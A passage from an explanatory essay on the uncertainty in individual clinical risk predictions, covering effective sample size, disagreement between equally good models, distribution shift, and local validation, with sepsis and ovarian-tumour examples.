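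The usual band also treats the model's estimates as fixed. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) add the uncertainty from the development sample. They trained a model on 1,231 heart attack patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimates are neither too extreme nor too close together, was 1.13. Its conventional interval was 0.91 to 1.34, and adding the uncertainty from the development sample widened it to 0.67 to 1.58. That uncertainty accounted for 78% of the variance in the slope but only 36% of the variance in the AUROC.

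Whether to include this extra uncertainty depends on what one wants to evaluate. A hospital may treat the model as a finished product and ask only how well it performs. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that the hospital should also consider the strength of the evidence behind the model, because popular models are often revised and a later version may perform differently.

### A number of similar patients

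The effective sample size expresses this sampling uncertainty as a number of similar patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Effective sample size* gives the formula as p × (1 − p) divided by the variance of the estimated probability. Anna's standard error of 0.10 gives 16, so her doctor could say that the prediction is effectively based on about 16 women like her, even if the developers used 400. By the same formula, the effective sample size is about 77 for the CRASH patient's estimate and only about 11 for the small heart attack model's estimate of 0.24.

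The effective sample size can be larger than the number of people in the data who share the patient's findings. Of the 453 participants in the foot-ulcer study, only about 10 would have all three findings, but the interval for such patients implies an effective sample size of about 20. The extra information comes from people with one or two of the findings, because the model assumes that each finding has the same effect on the log odds whether or not the others are present. In logistic regression, the effective sample size can even exceed the total number of patients when the estimated risk is very close to 0.

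A larger effective sample size does not always mean a better prediction. *Effective sample size* describes a sample of 1,214 heart attack patients, 28 of whom arrived in shock. In a logistic model with age and shock, the effective sample sizes for those 28 ranged from about 22 to 56. Leaving shock out of the model would make these sizes much larger, but it would worsen the estimates for these patients, because shock is a strong predictor of death. Model A has the same problem. Its 0.05 for Anna has an effective sample size of 200, while a model that used both findings without assuming how they combine would base its 0.20 on only 20 women.

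In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine learning by using the bootstrap to estimate the variance. They trained five types of model on the same 23,034 American heart attack patients and tested them on patients from other countries. The models included elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights, and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

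| Model | AUROC in other countries | Median effective sample size | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 |

The models discriminated about equally well, but for half of the patients, the random forest's estimate was no more precise than one based on about four similar patients. For most of these patients, the data contained far more than four similar people. The low figure means the forest's estimate for a given patient depended heavily on which patients happened to be in the training data. Thomassen and colleagues used the forest software's default settings, so a forest with different settings might do better.

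The bootstrap can also be wrong. In simulations where the correct answer was approximately known, resampling patients greatly overestimated the effective sample size for the random forest and underestimated it for the neural network. Keeping the patients' findings and simulating new outcomes from the fitted model worked better. Developers can save the refitted models and supply them with the main one, so that the software can calculate an effective sample size for each new patient.

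### What these figures hold fixed

Barreñada and colleagues object that the usual interval covers only estimation uncertainty, and the same objection applies to effective sample sizes. Both measures can therefore be most misleading when the training data are largest. If the Leuven developers had enough patients to give Anna an effective sample size of 1,600, her interval would shrink to between 0.18 and 0.22. But in the earlier comparison of hospitals, a correct 0.20 in Leuven became about 0.11 in Malmö and 0.31 in Rome, both far outside that range. A doctor in either city who read the interval as the full uncertainty would trust the prediction more, even though it would be just as wrong.

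Supporters of these measures acknowledge that they omit some sources of uncertainty. Thomassen and colleagues note that bootstrapping can include automated choices, such as the selection of predictors, but not differences in how developers would set up the procedure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues leave the choice of predictors, the form of the model and the selection of patients out of their calculations. They say that some omitted sources could be added, for instance by repeating the filling in of missing values within each bootstrap sample.

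Supporters of the interval can reply that a partial figure is still useful if it is labeled with what it covers. Barreñada and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that withholding predictions because of estimation uncertainty alone, for example when the effective sample size is below 10, may be a good start. That rule would be lenient. At a risk of 0.20, an effective sample size of 10 gives an interval from about 0.05 to 0.54, and the prediction for the heart attack patient with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58 would narrowly pass.

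Even so, a wide interval is a good reason not to rely on that model's estimate, because the sources of uncertainty it omits are unlikely to make the estimate more certain. A narrow interval is a much weaker reason to rely on it. A label for Anna's interval might read "0.07 to 0.46, if the model has the right form and you resemble the women treated in Leuven between 1999 and 2015." The CRASH calculator labels its range only as a 95% confidence interval, and a patient's family probably won't know what that leaves out, though a statistician may.

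## The case for showing where equally good models disagree

Another team could build a model that is just as accurate overall as Anna's but puts her on the other side of the threshold. Her interval doesn't account for this possibility, which researchers call model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many think it makes some predictions arbitrary. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) argue that a patient's treatment may then depend on which model the developers happened to choose, rather than on anything in her data. On this view, a doctor who sees 0.20 should also learn whether other good models would have led to a different decision.

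### Counting the people affected

Near-best models are usually defined by their loss, a measure of a model's errors such as the share of cases it gets wrong. If L* is the lowest loss any model of the chosen kind achieves, the near-best models are those with a loss of at most L* + ε, where ε is a small margin the researcher picks. Nobody can list every near-best neural network, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those whose loss is within ε of the lowest in the pool.

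*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposed two measures of how much these models differ. Ambiguity is the share of people who get conflicting predictions from at least two near-best models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developers swapped the model in use for another near-best model. The table below gives a worked example of both, using five imaginary women whose surgeons later established the diagnosis.

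| Patient | Diagnosis | Model 1 (in use) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | malignant | malignant | benign | malignant | benign |
| Carla | malignant | malignant | malignant | malignant | benign |
| Dina | benign | benign | benign | malignant | benign |
| Eva | benign | malignant | benign | benign | benign |
| Fay | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| Share wrong | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

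With a margin of 0.10, Models 1 to 3 are near-best and Model 4 is not. Beth, Dina and Eva get conflicting predictions, so the ambiguity is 0.60. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 changes the predictions for Beth and Eva, and replacing it with Model 3 changes those for Dina and Eva, so the discrepancy is 0.40. With a margin of 0.20, Model 4 is also near-best. The ambiguity rises to 0.80, because Model 4's prediction for Carla differs from the others, and the discrepancy rises to 0.60.

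Both figures describe the group, and ambiguity is the same whether one model in 100 disagrees or the models split evenly. A more useful figure for one person is her decision disagreement, the share of plausible models that put her on the minority side of the decision threshold. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. With the 0.10 margin, it is a third for Beth and 0 for Fay.

### Different inputs

In 2019, general practitioners in England used a model called QRISK2 to decide whom to offer statins. The threshold was a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model with the records of about 3.9 million patients and then changed it in steps. They first added the extra predictors from its successor, QRISK3, then others from the medical literature, such as anxiety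 and alcohol abuse, then the calendar year, and then the region. Finally, they replaced the average values that the calculator uses for missing measurements with more realistic ones.

Among women whose risk was 9% to 10% in the first version, the usual confidence interval ran on average from 9.1% to 9.9%, so a doctor who relied on it would have thought these estimates were very precise. In the final version, 95% of these women had risks between 4.4% and 16.3%. For men the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Yet Harrell's C, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men.

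The versions may not have been equally good. Accounting for calendar year made the largest difference, because the rate of new disease was falling by about 4% a year, enough to roughly halve it between 1998 and 2016. Harrell's C depends on how a model ranks patients, and a correction shared by everyone assessed in the same year doesn't change their ranking. Harrell's C therefore couldn't show which version was right for patients in 2016, though a calibration check on recent patients could have. Pate and colleagues estimated that the final version would move 3.8 million people in England from above the statin threshold to below it. If the fall in disease was real, most of that disagreement came from an outdated model, which developers could have corrected.

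Choosing other predictors still mattered, however. Before the researchers added the calendar year, the women's range was already 7.7% to 16.1%.

### Small changes in the training data

Outcomes depend partly on chance, so the same patients in a training set could have had different outcomes. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, study how much different outcomes would have changed each person's prediction. They fit a model, use its probabilities to simulate new outcomes for the same people, fit the model again, and repeat. They call the variance of a person's predictions across these models "regret". In their simplest example, where n people share the same features and nobody else's data affects their estimate, regret is p × (1 − p) / n. This is the formula for effective sample size, rearranged, and Anna's effective sample size of 16 gives a regret of 0.01. This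 form of multiplicity is therefore a kind of estimation uncertainty, but it leaves out the variation from sampling different patients.

George and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts late payment, using data on about 13 million American mortgages. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which means that the predicted probability typically moved by less than one percentage point. The other 2% were about 260,000 loans, with regret as high as 0.022, a typical change of about 15 points. Loans to borrowers with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret. The method is approximate because it treats the fitted probabilities as true. In a test on bank data, where the researchers had set the true probabilities themselves, it usually underestimated the highest regrets.

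Developers also change the data, for example when they fill in missing values. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) deleted values at random from American census data, filled the gaps in different ways, and trained 100 models each time to predict income. Ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how they filled the gaps. They used methods designed to push ambiguity down or up, so this range is closer to the largest effect the choice can have than to its usual effect.

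Their work also shows why low ambiguity can be misleading. Suppose a developer accepts any model that gets at most 20% of the training cases wrong. With one way of filling the gaps, three models have error rates of 18%, 19% and 19%, so all three qualify. Another way blurs the difference between high and low earners, and the error rates rise to 19%, 21% and 21%. Now only one model qualifies and the ambiguity is zero, although the predictions are less accurate. Ganesh and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that when two datasets differ in one record, the one with more overlap between the classes has a smaller set of acceptable models. In their experiments with datasets that differed more, greater overlap also tended to go with lower ambiguity. An ambiguity figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports the cutoff and the accuracy.

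### The same data, trained again

Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same settings produces two different models if the random numbers differ. Those numbers determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Lockfisch and colleagues measured the effect in five types of medical image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays), using four types of network already trained on everyday photographs. For each of the 20 combinations of image type and network, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They called a case unstable if the 50 models did not all agree. With one type of network, 1.2% of the blood-cell images were unstable, while 50% of the breast ultrasounds were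 unstable with another.

The 50% figure includes images on which only one model disagreed with the rest. Two models picked at random from that ultrasound pool disagreed on about 11% of the 156 test images. This is the better estimate of how often two hospitals would give the same woman different answers if each had trained its own copy of the model.

It is also doubtful that all 50 models were "equally valid". Lockfisch and colleagues treated two models as equally good if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped. With only 156 images, these intervals are so wide that the best ultrasound model, which got 7.1% of the images wrong, could count as equal to one that got more than 17% wrong. They also tried McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two models got right. It found a significant difference between the best model and 20 of the other 49.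 That comparison favours the best model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the test results. When they instead compared the others with the model they had tuned before training the rest, the test found a significant difference for only one. So a large group of these models, though not the whole pool, was probably about equally good.

Tuning did not solve the problem. The researchers chose the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, by trying three values on a single model. That model was no better than the others. Models that did well on the validation images, which developers normally use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images.

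Larger networks agreed more often when they were also more accurate. For retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, a network with nearly four times as many weights raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. For chest X-rays, accuracy hardly changed, but about 5% of cases went from unanimous to split or from split to unanimous. When two types of model perform equally well, choosing between them may only change which patients get unstable predictions.

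To separate the sources of randomness, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in one pool, the data order in another and dropout in a third. On data in tables, the starting weights caused the most disagreement, and varying everything at once made little further difference. On images, the effects of the three sources were harder to tell apart. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of no more than half a percentage point. Ten categories leave more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no diagnosis, and none of the data was medical. Networks that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the input, so a doctor may get a different explanation for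 the same prediction from each model.

Some authors count training-run variation as part of estimation uncertainty, because both make a fitted model differ from the average of what the procedure would produce. Reporting them separately is still useful because they have different remedies. Anna's standard error of 0.10 is a variance of 0.01. Suppose 0.0064 of that comes from the sample of patients and 0.0036 from the training run. If the developers average 50 runs on the same data, the second part almost disappears. Her standard error falls to 0.08 and her effective sample size rises from 16 to about 25, without new patients. More runs would not reduce the 0.0064. Developers who report only the total may conclude that they need more patients when they could get part of the improvement from more computing time.

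### The same model on another computer

Even a finished model can give different answers on different computers, because chips round and add numbers in different ways. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the trained models, the records and the thresholds fixed, and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. This can change the decision made about someone, although it doesn't create another near-best model, since the weights stay the same.

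One of their models, a small language model, made 204,204 yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. Strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference. TF32, a faster setting that some common software turns on by default, keeps fewer digits when it multiplies numbers. It changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and only about 22 of the changed decisions were the same on both.

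Rounding can flip a decision only if the rounding error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. In the study's ordinary neural networks, every decision that TF32 changed had a score within 0.00021 of the threshold. TF32 changed no decisions in logistic regression or tree-based models. Anna's estimate is 0.20 and her threshold is 0.10, so this kind of rounding would not change her decision.

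Compressing the model has a larger effect. When Zhang and Chu ran the language model with 8-bit numbers, up to 4.1% of its decisions about hospital readmission changed. The model was hardly better than chance at that task, so the figure may be unusually high. This setup also rounds the weights and uses different software, so it is closer to installing a new model than to moving the old one. A hospital that switches to a compressed version should test it again.

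### Averaging, voting and flagging

When several good models are available, Apicella and colleagues suggest averaging their probabilities or taking a majority vote, and treating people on whom the models disagree as uncertain cases. Averaging helps in the earlier table of 400 imaginary women. With the same benefits and harms as before, a hospital that operates on every woman whose predicted probability is at least 0.10 gains 500 units with either Model A, which gives Anna 0.05, or Model B, which gives her 0.35. If it averages the two probabilities, it also operates on the 40 women on whom the models disagree, and gains 520 units. The average for these women is 0.20, which happens to match the share of them who have cancer, but real averages may not match so well.

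A majority vote can lead to a worse decision than averaging, because it ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold. Suppose three equally credible models give estimates of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.42 for a woman considering surgery. Two of the three are below the threshold, so a majority vote would reject surgery. But the expected gain from surgery depends on the average, which is 0.20 and above the threshold, so surgery is the better choice.

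Both methods mostly remove the arbitrariness that comes from training-run variation, though one objection is that they only hide it. Suppose 60% of training runs would put a woman above the threshold. If two hospitals each train one model, they will give her different decisions 48% of the time. If each trains 101 models and takes a majority vote, they will differ only about 4% of the time, so her decision no longer depends much on the random numbers. Only people on whom the models split nearly 50–50 still get an arbitrary decision, and they are now easy to identify.

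The objection is stronger when the models differ in type or inputs. Unlike training runs, reasonable models have no natural way to be sampled, so anyone averaging them still has to choose which ones to include. An average of nine models like Model A and one like Model B would give Anna 0.08, just below her threshold. Averaging also hides the spread, which her doctor needs when deciding whether to look further, so developers should show the spread alongside the average.

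Lockfisch and colleagues go further and let a group of models answer only when all of them agree, leaving the other cases to a doctor. Requiring agreement made the answers more reliable overall, but it can't catch mistakes that the models share. With one type of network, even the best of the 50 X-ray models got 16.4% of the test answers wrong, while two models picked at random disagreed on less than 3%. Most of the errors were therefore shared, and a doctor who reviewed only the disagreements would miss them.

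Developers can also use disagreement to find where they need more data. George and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whose outcomes to collect, by highest regret and at random. Choosing by regret improved the model faster on breast cancer and bank data, but not consistently on sleep apnoea data.

### Whether an arbitrary prediction can be legitimate

Developers can normally defend a model by saying that it is the best one they have. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that this defence fails when several models are equally good, because it gives no reason to choose the model that affects a patient in one way over a model that affects them in another. They think this matters especially in medicine, where patients have a right to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They argue that a patient can't properly consent if the basis for a decision varies unpredictably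 between equally valid models.

According to Lockfisch and colleagues, Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently wrong unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Creel and Hellman worry more about one arbitrary system shutting the same people out everywhere. Suppose 40% of good models would reject a loan applicant. The chance that five banks all reject her is about 1% if each picks a good model independently, but 40% if they all use the same one. Ganesh and colleagues cite later work by Gur-Arieh and Lee, who prefer diversity where many organisations make similar decisions or the question is one of values, and consistency where one organisation decides or the question is factual. Whether Anna's tumour is malignant is a factual question, so by this reasoning her hospital should aim for consistency.

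The main reply, from Barreñada and colleagues, is that a model only has to leave patients better off on average. This reply is strong in the example of the imaginary women, where operating on all 400 would gain 400 units, operating on none would gain nothing, and using either Model A or Model B would gain 500. A woman who knew only these totals before her examination would have good reason to want the hospital to use one of the models, and no reason to care which.

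But she would have reason to want both, since together they gain 520. Model A's usefulness across the population justifies using it instead of no model, but not ignoring Model B when the hospital has it and the two disagree about Anna. Her doctor should tell her about that disagreement, because it comes from a blood result that one model leaves out, and they can discuss the result or order another test. If 50 training runs of the same model split 30 to 20 over her, the developers should average their estimates before she sees a number. Such a split still means her estimate is probably close to the threshold. Her doctor should tell her that, but doesn't need to mention the random starting weights.

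## The case for checking whether the model applies to this person and place

Suppose 100 good models agree on a risk of about 0.20 for Anna, each with a narrow interval. If the developers trained all 100 on patients from Leuven and Anna is at a small hospital somewhere else, the models can all be wrong about her in the same way. Some researchers therefore think doctors should ask whether a model suits the patient and the hospital before they ask how precise its estimate is. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no single test can settle this, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. A good result at one hospital applies only to that place and time, so they advise against calling any model "externally valid".

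### Measurements that mean different things

Even simple facts can depend on who records them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. About 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from differences between clinicians. Some recorded it for almost none of the women they assessed, and others for about one in five. A later survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

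A model can also rely on a hospital's equipment and routines. In another of their examples, researchers trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-rays from several sites, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When they matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar factors, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital details, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network could therefore perform much worse at a hospital that has one scanner and its own way of setting priorities.

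A model can make worse predictions when its inputs are measured more precisely than its training data. Suppose that half of the variance in recorded tumour size in the training data is random measurement error. In a simple linear model with size as the only input, the fitted weight will be about half of what it would be if size had been measured without error. At a clinic with very precise scanners, the model's predictions would respond only about half as much to tumour size as they should.

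Hospitals may also define the outcome differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits. They checked the same scores against three definitions that American hospitals, researchers and health agencies use. By these definitions, 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of the visits involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. A model whose estimates averaged 2% would be too low by the first definition, about right by the second and too high by the third.

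### Different patients

The patients themselves can differ in several ways, which statisticians call distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of findings changes but the risk for any given set of findings does not. A clinic might see younger women with smaller tumours, but 20 of every 100 women with Anna's findings would still have cancer, so her 0.20 would still be right. In a prevalence shift, the share of women with cancer changes, but the mix of findings stays the same among women with cancer and among women without it. In a concept shift, the findings become stronger or weaker evidence of cancer. A raised CA125 is weaker evidence where many women have endometriosis, which also raises it. Any of these changes can also happen gradually at one hospital, which researchers call drift.

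Prevalence varies a lot for ovarian tumours. In a study at 17 centres in seven countries, which Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. In Leuven the figure was 37%. If only prevalence differs, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

Anna's risk of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Before her findings are known, a woman in Leuven has odds of cancer of 37/63, or 0.59. Anna's findings therefore lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.43. At a hospital where 10% of tumours are malignant, the starting odds are 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.047, a probability of about 0.045. Specialist surgery would then lose 0.55 units on average instead of gaining 1, so the surgeon should advise against it. At a prevalence of 26%, Anna's risk would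 be 0.13, still above her threshold of 0.10. The advice changes when prevalence falls below about 21%.

This calculation assumes that the findings are distributed the same way at both hospitals among women with cancer, and likewise among women without it. The 17-centre study gives some reason to doubt that. Every model in it had a higher AUROC at oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than elsewhere (0.85 to 0.93), and a difference in prevalence alone would not change the AUROC. Unless chance explains the gap, the findings of women with the same diagnosis also differed between the two kinds of centre, perhaps because cancers at smaller hospitals look less obvious on a scan. The advice for Anna is still fairly safe. The prevalence of 10% equals her threshold, so her risk could reach 0.10 only if her findings no longer counted as evidence against cancer.

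Prevalence can also differ because of how researchers choose patients. The Leuven data include only women who had surgery, whereas doctors might use the model for every woman with a tumour. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* also included women whose doctors monitored the tumour instead of removing it, and used follow-up at about 12 months to decide whether those tumours were benign.

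### What a clinic can notice before it has outcomes

A clinic can compare its records with the training data as soon as patients arrive, without waiting for diagnoses. It can look at average ages, tumour sizes, units and missing values.

| What changes | Is 0.20 still right for Anna? | Can the clinic notice before it has outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| How staff measure findings | Often not | Often, if the recorded values change |
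| Only the mix of findings | Yes, if it was right before | Yes |
| Only the prevalence | No, but the clinic can correct it | Partly, because the mix of findings changes too |
| What the findings indicate | Probably not | No, unless the mix of findings also changes |

But the same change in the records can have different causes. Suppose that scans look suspicious in 80% of women with cancer and 20% of women without it. In Leuven, with a prevalence of 37%, about 42% of scans would look suspicious. At another clinic, only 26% do. If this is a prevalence shift, 10% of the clinic's patients have cancer, because 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 is 0.26. If it is a covariate shift, a suspicious scan still means a 70% risk and any other scan a 13% risk, as in Leuven, and 28% of the patients have cancer. Anna's risk would be about 0.045 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The clinic can't tell from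 the scans which is true, but it could soon tell from diagnoses, because among 200 women, about 20 would have cancer in the first case and 55 in the second.

Software can calculate an out-of-distribution score, which measures how unusual a patient's findings are compared with the training data. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how findings vary together. For example, if two findings have a correlation of 0.8, a woman two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A woman two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of 6.3, although neither of her values is further from average. The training data contain few or no women like the second, so her prediction depends on the model's assumptions. Reporting formats for chemical safety already include a similar check for each new substance.

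A low score is much less informative. Anna's findings could be ordinary at the hospital where 10% of tumours are malignant, and her 0.20 would still be more than four times too high. A clinic that enters solid tissue by volume would record 0.005 for her instead of 0.17, but this wouldn't look odd because many benign cysts have almost no solid tissue. Comparing several months of records with the training data would be more likely to expose this data-entry mistake.

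The intervals described earlier do not reliably widen in these situations. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that most methods for measuring uncertainty are calibrated only when the training data and new cases come from the same source. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, needs a similar condition for its usual guarantee to hold.

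### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, reports that researchers there tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes figures from that test. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it also raised about 160 alerts for patients without sepsis.

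Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently. They had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition was imprecise but did not think its analysis was wrong. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 would not have known how well the model found sepsis that its doctors had not yet recognised.

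The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results from three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the results came from a single study of nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Each hospital had tens of thousands of stays, so its confidence interval was at most 0.03 wide, but even a result that precise was a poor guide to how the model would perform at another hospital. The two hospitals with the most sepsis had the lowest AUROCs. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Correcting for prevalence can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients.

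In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each made this adjustment. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But it caught 60% of sepsis cases at an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. At each site's own threshold, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

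These results may make the model look somewhat better than it is. Staff saw the alerts, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. However, the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version.

The second version also has a rule for when a patient's score applies. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. Because hospitals differ in how fast they do blood counts, the rule excluded about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

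### Testing at several hospitals

Developers with data from several hospitals can look for this kind of variation before they release a model. In leave-one-site-out validation, they train the model on all the hospitals except one, test it on that one, and repeat until they have left out each hospital once. With the ovarian data, they could train on Leuven and Malmö and test on Rome, then leave out each of the other two in turn. At each left-out hospital, they can check what percentage of women with estimates near 0.20 had cancer. If it was 10% at one hospital and 30% at another, a doctor at a fourth should be wary of an estimate of 0.20, although the check does not produce a corrected risk for Anna.

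Developers can also use the results to calculate a prediction interval, a range for the model's performance at a new hospital. It is wider than the confidence interval for the average because performance varies between hospitals. For the first sepsis model, the confidence interval for the average AUROC was 0.61 to 0.70. Treating the 11 results as independent gives a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.79, so at a twelfth hospital the model might have performed anywhere from no better than chance to fairly well.

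A prediction interval for calibration can alert a patient's doctor to errors that an interval from the development data would not show. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 the model predicted, and the prediction interval for a new group ran from 23 to 189. If every patient's estimate were off by the same proportion, a patient with an estimated risk of 0.20 could have a true risk anywhere from 0.05 to 0.38. Errors are rarely that uniform, and this model's estimates were also too extreme, so the range is only a rough guide for one person.

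### Local checks and corrections

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. This would replace the usual practice of testing a model on one or a few outside datasets and then calling it reliable. Their argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works. They would question how a model of hospital readmission could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, care and record-keeping differ so much.

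A hospital can first test the model on its old records and then run it in silent mode, where the software records predictions but doctors don't see them. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months in a system of nine hospitals. Silent mode also prevents alerts from influencing the outcome.

If the estimates turn out too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate them, most simply by adding the same constant to everyone's log odds. Surgeons in Great Britain and Ireland could have done this for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that its average estimate was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% in 2011, when 2.8% died. Reducing the average from 7.6% to 2.8% would mean subtracting roughly 1.05 from everyone's log odds, which would turn an estimate of 0.20 into about 0.08. The AUROC showed no steady decline over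 those years, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis model for drift every week and found none, but their two weekly measures depend on how the model ranks patients and how many have sepsis, so they could have missed estimates that were uniformly too high.

Recalibration changes the estimates of everyone with the same prediction by the same amount. It would not correct Anna's estimate from the earlier Model A, which was already calibrated but gave her far too low a risk.

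Small hospitals may also lack the data for a local check. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that set a minimum of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Where 10% of tumours are malignant, a clinic needs records of 1,000 women to include 100 cancers. At 200 women a year, that takes five years, and by then its patients and scanners may have changed. This is one reason to keep testing models at many hospitals as well as locally. A single year of local records is still enough for a rough estimate of prevalence. If 20 of 200 women had cancer, the prevalence is probably between 0.07 and 0.15, which gives Anna a corrected risk between 0.03 and 0.07. If the correction's assumption holds, that range is low enough to advise against specialist surgery.

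A model is harder to monitor when its predictions lead to effective treatment. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 0.20 risk of a complication, and doctors who see this estimate give a treatment that prevents half of the complications. Only 10 patients have one, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates 0.20 to 0.10, doctors may stop treating these patients, and the complications will return. To avoid this, the hospital needs to record which patients were treated because of the prediction and account for that treatment when it checks the model. The problem does not arise in the same way for Anna's tumour, which is already benign or malignant when the model makes its estimate.

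### Shifts that nobody has seen

All of these checks look for differences that someone has already observed or thought of. Barreñada and colleagues consider applicability uncertainty "hardly quantifiable", and Haußmann and colleagues note that the size of a shift typically cannot be observed. Van Calster and colleagues accept that even good recent results from tens of hospitals would not guarantee that a model works at the next one. A sceptic could conclude that any figure for this uncertainty is a guess.

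In *Calibrated inference* (2022), Jeong and Rothenhäusler propose a way to include the shift between populations in an interval. They treat the difference between the population that supplied the data and the one of interest as random, much like the difference between one sample of patients and another. The variance of the estimate then comes from both sampling and the shift, and adding patients reduces only the sampling part. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes such intervals as valid on average over both samples and shifts.

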